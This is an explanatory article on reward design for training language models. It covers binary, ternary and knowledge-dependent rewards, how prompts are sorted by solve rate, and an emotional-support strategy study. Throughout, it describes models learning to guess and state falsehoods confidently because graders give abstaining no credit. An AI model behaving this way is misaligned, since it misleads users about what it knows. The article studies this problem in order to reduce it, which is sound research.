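# Reinforcement Learning with Rewards Set by What a Language Model Knows

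## Why a single reward for every prompt encourages guessing

Reinforcement learning is one way developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model answers many prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually the grader uses the same scoring rule, or reward, for every prompt. Less common methods first measure how reliably the model can answer each prompt, then use different rules for those it answers well, those it answers some of the time, and those it cannot answer. These methods aim to reduce confident false answers without making the model decline questions it could have answered.

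### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

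A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain (decline to answer, usually by saying "I don't know"). The hallucination rate is the share of all questions, including those the model abstains on, that it answers wrongly. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by knowing more or by answering fewer questions.

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although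 it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. For example, a model that answered every question wrong, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error. But calibration matters for abstention, because a model can abstain at the right times only if some internal signal tracks how likely its answer is to be correct. Some evidence suggests that such a signal exists before reinforcement learning starts. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. That comparison does not establish that the reward caused the change.

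### How reinforcement learning turns scores into changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text (pretraining) and then reshape its behaviour (post-training). Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. For each prompt, the training program draws several answers from the current model. A grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, gives each answer a numerical score. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others.

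Deciding which answers to raise requires a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

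advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

Suppose a prompt asks for the birth year of a minor politician, and the model's four sampled answers are one correct year, two wrong years and one "I don't know". The grader gives +1 for the correct answer and −1 for everything else, so the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The correct answer's advantage is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.87, or about +1.73, and each of the other three has an advantage of about −0.58. Training therefore makes the correct year more likely, and it discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages each wrong year.

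As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how the answer compares with the others to the same prompt. This is why developers tend to generate many answers per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

### A reward for correct answers alone

The reward in that example is a binary reward, which only distinguishes correct answers from everything else. It has worked well when every problem has an answer that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers per question and rewarding them mainly for correct final answers, but also for formatting. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

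Factual recall is different, because a model can't reason its way to a birthday it never learned. Let p be the probability that an attempted answer is correct. With rewards of +1 and −1, an attempt earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and an abstention earns −1. The attempt earns 2p more, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. The same is true with rewards of 1 and 0, where an attempt earns p on average and an abstention earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and therefore a higher average reward than "I don't know".

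Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Every binary grader accepts at least one response that is not an abstention. Because the list of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them has a positive probability of being accepted, while an abstention has a probability of zero.

This carries over into training with GRPO. An abstention always receives the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can never be positive. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal, so training on that prompt favors neither. If one guess happens to be right, it gets a positive advantage and any abstentions in the group get a negative one.

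Wei and colleagues also observed this effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using the binary reward. They tested it on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, without access to a search engine. Before training, it answered 40.1% of the questions correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 15.4%. After training, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never abstained. A developer looking only at accuracy would have seen an improvement of 2.7 percentage points, but the hallucination rate rose by 12.7 points.

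### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* places this incentive in a longer account that starts with pretraining. Its central idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. The test set is half true statements and half random plausible errors. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms. One term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right (a person has 364 wrong birthdays). The other is small when the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce.

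Spelling follows patterns, so a good classifier makes few mistakes on it, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model toward that behaviour. They argue that it has not done so because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no such credit.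 The tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit, but under its rubric an "I don't know" may still score below a fair response that contains hallucinations. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

The mathematics is not in dispute, but the claim about how the industry behaves is harder to test. The closest evidence is an experiment in the *Nature* paper. Kalai and colleagues took four leading models of late 2025 and added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 28% to 9%, while accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost accuracy. When the score subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved the result for all four. Scoring by accuracy therefore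 penalizes a measure that reduces hallucination. The experiment does not show how often developers have rejected such measures for that reason.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious fix is to reward a wrong answer less than an abstention. The ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected reward for an attempt is still 2p − 1, but the reward for abstaining is now 0. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds 0.5.

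The same four answers about the politician now receive rewards of +1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. The correct year has an advantage of +1.51, each wrong year has −0.90, and the abstention has +0.30. Training now makes the abstention more likely, because wrong answers outnumber right ones and pull the mean below zero. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the mean would be positive and training would make the abstention less likely. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, models trained this way kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions.

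The penalty doesn't have to be one point. If a wrong answer loses L points, an attempt scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 0 points for abstaining when p exceeds L/(1 + L). The table gives this average at several values of p, for the penalties that Kalai and colleagues use.

| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
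| 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a slip for 3.)

A wrong load limit for an elevator could do far more harm than a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for, so the right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. The models they tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A scoring rule can set how confident a model should be before it answers, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

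### Letting the reward depend on the prompt

The binary and ternary rewards are both uniform, meaning that the same rule applies to every prompt. Under the ternary reward, the value of an attempt, 2p − 1, varies with p, so the reward favours answering easy questions and abstaining on hard ones. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is therefore a little unfair in objecting that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult because it fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question. However, the reward for abstaining does not vary. "I don't know" earns 0 whether the model would get the question right every time or never.

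Pan and colleagues derive a replacement, 1 − 2p, which is +1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. An attempt and an abstention are still worth the same at p = 0.5, but the difference in their values is twice as large on either side of that point, so the incentive to choose correctly is stronger.

Their proposal is one instance of a region-based reward, a reward whose rule depends on how well the model can already answer the prompt. Such a reward needs an estimate of p for each prompt, usually the solve rate, which is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. In the simplest scheme, a prompt is highly known if all the sampled answers are correct, weakly known if only some are, and unknown if none are. The developer can then reward abstaining on unknown prompts, and either not reward or penalize abstaining on prompts the model has shown it can answer.

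## How prompts are sorted into highly known, weakly known and unknown

To estimate a solve rate, researchers put the same question to the model several times. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw K answers from the model, with some randomness so that they can differ.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Divide the number of correct answers by K to get the solve rate.
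4. Assign the prompt to a group: highly known (a solve rate of 1), weakly known (between 0 and 1) or unknown (0).

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, which is Punta Gorda. If a model answers correctly in three of ten attempts and says "Belmopan" in the other seven, the solve rate is 0.3 and the prompt is weakly known. The same prompt could fall into another group with a different K, more or less randomness in the model's answers, different wording or stricter grading.

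### Four categories of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a four-category version of this scheme in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to know whether supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce reference answers, does harm when the model doesn't already know those answers, so they had to find out what the model knew before fine-tuning.

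They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions such as "Where was [person] born?" For each question they wrote ten prompts, each starting with a different set of four solved examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and 16 answers generated with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

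| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column is a check on the categories. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of all four, then tested it on separate questions sorted the same way. The categories predicted very well which of these questions the model would get right.

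### What fine-tuning on unknown facts does

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the training set at 6,142 questions and varied the share that were unknown. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm.

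Longer training was harmful. A model trained only on unknown facts had a test accuracy of 37.5% at its best point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On HighlyKnown test questions its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so it was now getting wrong many facts it had previously known. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts barely changed (40.5% to 40.0%). Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

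test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

Learning an unknown fact therefore cost about as much accuracy as learning a known one gained.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the reference answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained without the replacement answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all test questions, the replacement reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%, even though each label was based on 170 answers.

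That study used only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. In the smallest model, accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when they left those facts out. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points.

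The two papers explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. Those about realistic-sounding names made the model forget real facts, but up to a million about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of making things up should have appeared in both cases, so they attribute most of the damage to interference between similar names.

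Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers without showing it the reference answer, so it can't teach the model an unknown fact in the same way. These experiments are a good reason to treat unknown prompts separately, but they don't show which reward to use.

### From four categories to three

*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by drawing ten answers to each from the model. Each prompt is a conversation with a distressed person, and the model answers by choosing a support strategy from a fixed list. An answer counts as correct if it matches the strategy in the dataset. A prompt is highly known if all ten answers are correct, weakly known if only some are, and unknown if none are.

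This merges MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown into one weakly known group, though only roughly, because Zhou and colleagues take no greedy answers. A HighlyKnown question becomes weakly known if one random answer is wrong, and a WeaklyKnown question is often classed as unknown because its correct answer is too rare to appear in ten attempts.

Merging MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown also discards useful information. In the table above, the fine-tuned model got 67.6% of MaybeKnown questions right but only 14.1% of WeaklyKnown ones. Training on MaybeKnown questions alone gave the best overall accuracy of any single category (43.6%), and accuracy stayed near that level over 50 passes. Training on WeaklyKnown questions alone gave 39.2% at its best point, and accuracy later fell to 35.4%. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving out both middle categories.

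*UALIGN* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) treats a question as known if at least one of ten answers is correct. A question the model gets right once therefore has the same label as one it gets right every time, although the method also uses the solve rate itself in training.

### Number of answers, temperature and wording

K varies a good deal between methods. Xue and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use 10. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a method that sorts questions into four states by combining the solve rate with answer entropy, use 6. Wei and colleagues draw 256 answers and call a question "out-of-knowledge" if none is correct. (Dong and colleagues describe 6 as the UALIGN setting, although the UALIGN paper gives 10. A sample UALIGN prompt that they reproduce has a solve rate of 0.833, or five out of six, so the paper and its data may not match.)

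The reported tests suggest that sampling a small number of answers per question is enough. Xue and colleagues compared K = 1, 4, 7 and 10 sampled answers and found that the gains tapered off. Zhou and colleagues found the same and did not go above 10 because of the computation required. Dong and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from 8, 10 or 12. However, these tests measure the model's performance after training, not how many labels are right, and average performance may hardly change even if many borderline labels are wrong. When answers are short, the extra computation is also a weak reason to stop at 10. Xue and colleagues needed 18 minutes to sample one answer to each of 10,000 questions from an 8-billion-parameter model, and only 25 minutes to sample ten answers to each.

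Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.8. The chance of drawing the right answer is about 9% at a temperature of 0.6, used by Wei and colleagues, 3% at 0.4, used by Zhou and colleagues, and 0.1% at 0.2, used by Xue and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues. If ten answers were drawn, the question would be classed as unknown 39%, 74% and 99% of the time at these three temperatures, even though the model is the same.

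At low temperatures, most of the variety in the model's answers has to come from the prompt, so Xue, Zhou, Dong and their colleagues put a different solved example in front of the question each time. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of examples changed the model's answers even when the examples were of the same kind as the question. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model later correctly answered more of the questions labeled unknown, so the labels were less reliable.

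### How often the labels are wrong

A question's true solve rate, p, is the share of correct answers over a very large number of attempts. The chance that K independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^K. The table shows how often a question the model can sometimes answer would be labeled unknown.

| True solve rate | K = 6 | K = 10 | K = 16 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 90% | 85% | 8% |
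| 0.05 | 74% | 60% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 35% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

At K = 10, a question the model gets right one time in ten has about a 35% chance of being classified as unknown. Ten wrong answers in a row are compatible with a true solve rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

The same arithmetic applies to highly known prompts. A question with a true solve rate of 0.9 has a 35% chance of ten correct answers out of ten, which would hide the model's occasional mistakes. Drawing more answers reduces both sorting errors, but as K grows, almost every prompt moves into the weakly known group, because only a solve rate of exactly 0 or 1 keeps it out. At K = 256, even a question with a true solve rate of 0.99 would count as highly known only 8% of the time. A developer who wants many more samples would do better to set the cutoffs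 at, say, 0.05 and 0.95.

#### Lucky guesses

A model can answer correctly by guessing. One of Zhou and colleagues' two datasets has eight support strategies. A model choosing among them at random would pick the reference strategy at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%, so roughly three-quarters of the prompts on which it was purely guessing would count as weakly known. With the 16 strategies in the other dataset, the figure is 48%.

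Real models don't guess evenly. They overuse certain strategies, and Zhou and colleagues set out to correct this. Uneven guessing creates a different error. A model that always offered reassurance would appear to have complete knowledge of every prompt where reassurance was the reference strategy, and no knowledge of any other prompt.

Guessing can also affect how open factual questions are sorted, though less so. In the training data of Gekhman and colleagues, 71% of the questions about what type of music an artist plays fall into the two middle categories, compared with 43% of the questions about where a person was born. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since "rock" or "pop" is right for many artists, while any one town is the birthplace of few people.

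#### Marking errors

Gekhman and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. Of 100 rejected answers they checked, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were either more specific or less specific than the reference. Exact matching therefore makes some questions look less known than they are.

Xue and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. In a sample of 20 correct answers that exact matching had rejected, this rule accepted 18. But it can also accept answers that are too vague. One of their solved examples asks where in England Judi Dench was born and gives the answer "York, UK", so the rule would accept "UK".

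As K grows, lenient marking wrongly counts more questions as known, because a single accepted answer is enough. If a marker accepts one in every 100 wrong answers, a question that the model can never answer has about a 10% chance of counting as known with ten answers, and a 92% chance with 256.

### Labels fixed before training and labels that change with the model

Xue et al., Dong et al. and Wei et al. label their questions once, before reinforcement learning begins. This lets them use as many answers and prompts as their compute allows, but the labels stay fixed while the model changes during training. Wei et al. give this as the reason fixed labels did not improve on their ternary reward.

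Xue and colleagues argue that the change is small enough to ignore, partly because their training penalizes drift from the original model. They measured solve rates on 9,960 trivia questions from the validation set before and after training. The share with a solve rate below 0.5 fell from 42% to 38%, so at least 446 questions crossed that threshold. The true number could be higher, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Solve rates may also change more on the questions used in training.

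The alternative is to recompute the label each time a prompt comes up in training. GRPO already draws a group of answers to every prompt, so this requires no extra sampling. *KARL* (2026) describes a method that updates the labels this way as the model learns. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with groups of 16 answers. It counts a prompt as within the model's knowledge boundary if any final answer in the group is correct, and as beyond it otherwise.

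These labels are up to date but noisy. At K = 16, a prompt with a true solve rate of 0.1 would be labeled unknown about one time in five, so its label would often change from one sampling to the next even if the model stayed the same. The label also doesn't reflect how the model would respond to a different wording, because all the answers in a group come from the same prompt.

Abstentions add another source of error. Suppose a model is right in 30% of its attempts at a question. If it attempts the question all 16 times, there is only a 0.3% chance that none of the answers is correct. If it abstains three-quarters of the time, the chance rises to 29% because it makes fewer attempts, even though it knows just as much. A method that rewards abstaining on unknown prompts can therefore misclassify a prompt as unknown because the model abstained, and then reward the model for abstaining on it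 again.

### What "unknown" does and does not mean

A prompt is unknown if one version of the model, with one set of sampling settings, gave no answer that the marker accepted. Huang and colleagues note that their own labels also depend on the current model, K and the sampling method, and that an "unknown" label does not establish that the model's parameters lack the knowledge.

A model can contain a correct answer that sampling rarely or never produces. At each step, Wei and colleagues sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the right answer starts with a token outside that set, even 256 attempts will not produce it. On a reasoning problem, the model may have every fact it needs and still make a mistake in each attempt.

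The best evidence that the Unknown label usually reflects missing knowledge comes from Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned the model on five different training sets, one for each category and one with a natural mix of all four, and none of the resulting models answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They also tried showing the model the reference answer and asking whether it was true. The fine-tuned model did better on the questions this test classed as unknown than on those sampling had classed as unknown. But each of their sampling labels drew on 170 answers from ten prompts, and labels based on six or ten answers deserve less trust.

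## Accuracy and entropy rewards for each group of prompts

Once the prompts are labelled, the developer decides what to reward in each group. Zhou and colleagues use the solve rate of the model's sampled answers and the answer entropy, or how widely those answers vary. Their reward favours correct answers in every group. It also favours consistent answers on prompts the model knows fully or partly, and varied answers on prompts it doesn't know. They wanted to stop models from overusing a few kinds of emotional support, so their experiments are only indirectly relevant to hallucination.

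### Choosing a support strategy

In an emotional support conversation, one person describes a problem and a supporter tries to ease their distress. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, a dataset of these conversations in which crowdworkers played both roles. Supporters had to pass training first, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Before writing each message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies, and that choice later serves as the correct answer.

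The table gives each strategy's share of the ESConv messages, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) counted in *DecoupledESC*. The last column gives its share of the smaller test set that Zhou and colleagues use, which Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) built from ESConv for *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*

| Strategy | What the supporter does | ESConv | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
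| Question | asks about the problem | 20.7% | 12.8% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | repeats the person's point more concisely | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | describes what the person seems to feel | 7.8% | 12.7% |
| Self-disclosure | shares a similar experience | 9.4% | 17.2% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | encourages the person | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Providing suggestions | proposes something to try | 16.1% | 15.3% |
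| Information | offers facts or resources | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Others | exchanges greetings, or does anything not listed above | 18.0% | 2.6% |

Sometimes the crowdworker's choice is clearly right. In one conversation that Zhang and colleagues reprint, a person who has lost motivation to go to work asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. The crowdworker chose self-disclosure. A model chose to ask another question, which ignores the person's question. But if someone says they have just lost their job, a supporter could reasonably ask about it, reflect the person's feelings or offer reassurance. Liu and colleagues encouraged supporters to send several messages when they wanted to use several strategies, and *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) deals with replies that combine them.

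The solve rate on this task therefore measures how often the model agrees with one crowdworker. An "unknown" label is weaker evidence of missing knowledge here than for a question about a birthday, because some of the ten answers marked wrong may have been good.

Zhou and colleagues also use a second dataset, ExTES, which has 16 strategies.

Kang and colleagues studied the effects of models favouring certain strategies. Of the models they tested, GPT-4 was the best at choosing the reference strategy overall, but it did worse early in conversations, when supporters mostly ask questions and restate what they hear. It also tended to avoid the strategies suited to that stage. In their human evaluation, models with stronger preferences received lower ratings and gave more poor replies.

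### Two stages of training

Zhou and colleagues start with supervised fine-tuning on the strategies and replies in the dataset, which shows the model only one acceptable strategy for each conversation. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* that this training makes models rigid, because they never learn why another strategy would have been a poor choice.

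In the second stage, the model picks strategies itself and GRPO adjusts it according to the reward. Zhou and colleagues ran this stage with two rewards. The version they call GRPO (plain GRPO in the rest of this section) uses a uniform reward for choosing the reference strategy and following the required format. In their own method, the reward depends on the prompt's group.

### The reward

Let c be the solve rate and |S| the number of strategies. If p(s) is the share of the sampled answers that choose strategy s, the answer entropy is:

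e = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

The entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and reaches its maximum, log |S|, when they divide evenly among all the strategies. Dividing by log |S| puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is then:

- on known prompts: c + (1 − e/log |S|) − drift penalty
- on unknown prompts: c + e/log |S| − drift penalty

The examples below omit the penalty for drifting from the starting model because its coefficient is only 0.001. "Known" includes both highly known and weakly known prompts, so there are only two rules for the three groups.

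Suppose there are eight strategies and the model gives ten answers. Six match the reference, three give the same wrong strategy, and one gives a different wrong one, so the solve rate is 0.6. The entropy is about 0.90, or 43% of the maximum (log 8, about 2.08). The reward is 0.6 + (1 − 0.43), or about 1.17.

Now suppose all ten answers are wrong and are split 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 across the seven wrong strategies. The solve rate is 0, but the entropy is 91% of the maximum, so the reward is 0.91. If all ten answers had used the same wrong strategy, the reward would have been 0.

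The entropy term rewards variety because a model can't learn to prefer a correct answer it never produces. Under a uniform reward for correctness, ten wrong answers all score the same, so nothing in the reward pushes the model to try anything else. A model that always offers reassurance would keep doing so on every prompt where reassurance is wrong. The entropy term rewards it for trying other strategies, and with only eight to choose from, it has a good chance of finding the right one.

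*ARES* (2025), a method for training models to reason about images and text, similarly discourages uncertainty on easy problems and rewards it on hard ones, even when the answer is wrong. But Zhou and colleagues measure disagreement between answers, while *ARES* counts the uncertain tokens within a single answer, so its reward mainly affects how long the model reasons.

### What the formula encourages

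The following figures are calculations from the published formula, not experimental results. They all assume ten answers and eight strategies.

| Sampled answers | Rule | c | e/log 8 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | known | 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 6 correct, 4 on one wrong strategy | known | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 6 correct, 3 and 1 on two wrong strategies | known | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 6 correct, 4 on four wrong strategies | known | 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
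| 1 correct, 9 on one wrong strategy | known | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 1 correct, 9 split 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | known | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0 correct, 10 split 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | unknown | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0 correct, 10 on one wrong strategy | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The entropy term does not depend on which answers are correct. With six correct answers, the reward is higher if the four wrong answers are identical (1.28) than if they are all different (1.01). This is an odd incentive for a method meant to stop models from overusing particular strategies.

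A bigger difficulty appears when a prompt moves from one group to the other. Suppose the model whose ten wrong answers earn 0.91 changes one of a pair to the correct answer. If the training program recomputes the label, the prompt becomes weakly known, and the variety that earned a bonus now brings a penalty almost as large. The reward falls to 0.13 even though the model has improved. Recomputing labels therefore works badly for a model whose guesses are scattered, but well for a model stuck on one wrong strategy, whose first correct answer raises the reward from 0 to 0.94.

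If the label is fixed before training, the first correct answer among the scattered guesses raises the reward from 0.91 to 1.07, as it should. But the prompt stays labeled "unknown" however much the model learns. Ten correct answers would then earn 1.00, while three correct answers and one from each wrong strategy would earn 1.25, so the reward would discourage the model from settling on the right answer after finding it.

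Fixed labels can also cause trouble on known prompts. Suppose the model divides its answers between the correct strategy and one wrong strategy. The reward is c + 1 − e/log 8, and its slope is:

1 − log((1 − c)/c) ÷ log 8

The slope is zero when (1 − c)/c = 8, or c = 1/9. The reward is lowest there, at about 0.94, and rises to 2.00 if the model settles on the correct answer or to 1.00 if it settles on the wrong one. Below a solve rate of 1/9, a small move toward the wrong answer increases the reward. A prompt with one correct answer in ten, which counts as weakly known, is just inside this range. With 16 strategies the lowest point is at 1/17, so the range is smaller.

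These totals score a whole set of answers, but GRPO uses differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a total shared by all ten would cancel out. The calculations show which sets of answers the formula ranks highest, but the effect on training also depends on how the program assigns reward to each answer.

### Measuring accuracy and bias

Zhou and colleagues report two main scores, both taken from Kang and colleagues. Macro F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. For each strategy, it combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the reference uses the model found. It then averages the results across strategies, so that rare strategies count as much as common ones.

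The second score, preference bias, measures how strongly the model favours some strategies over others. Whenever the model picks strategy i and the reference is j, the calculation counts a win for i over j. It then fits a preference p to each strategy to explain the pattern of wins, much as chess ratings explain the results of games. The preferences average 1, and the bias is their standard deviation:

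bias = √(Σ(p − 1)² ÷ number of strategies)

A bias of 0 means the model favours no strategy. The highest possible value is √(|S| − 1), which is 2.65 for eight strategies and 3.87 for 16, so scores on the two datasets are on different scales.

The bias score can be misleading. After supervised fine-tuning in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model had a bias score of 2.65, the maximum for eight strategies, but a macro F1 of 31.25. A model that always chose the same strategy could not score above 12.5 on macro F1, so this one must have used several. Its bias score was probably so high because the score depends on how often the model picks a strategy relative to how often that strategy is the reference. A strategy that is almost never the reference can dominate the score even if the model picks it only occasionally.

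### Results

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

| Model and training | ESConv macro F1 | ESConv bias | ExTES macro F1 | ExTES bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised only | 22.10 | 1.79 | 40.48 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, plain GRPO | 26.26 | 1.73 | 45.96 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, rewards by group | 26.16 | 1.12 | 47.51 | 0.64 |
| Llama, supervised only | 21.79 | 1.30 | 41.34 | 0.83 |
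| Llama, plain GRPO | 22.69 | 1.27 | 45.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama, rewards by group | 24.27 | 1.03 | 48.79 | 0.73 |

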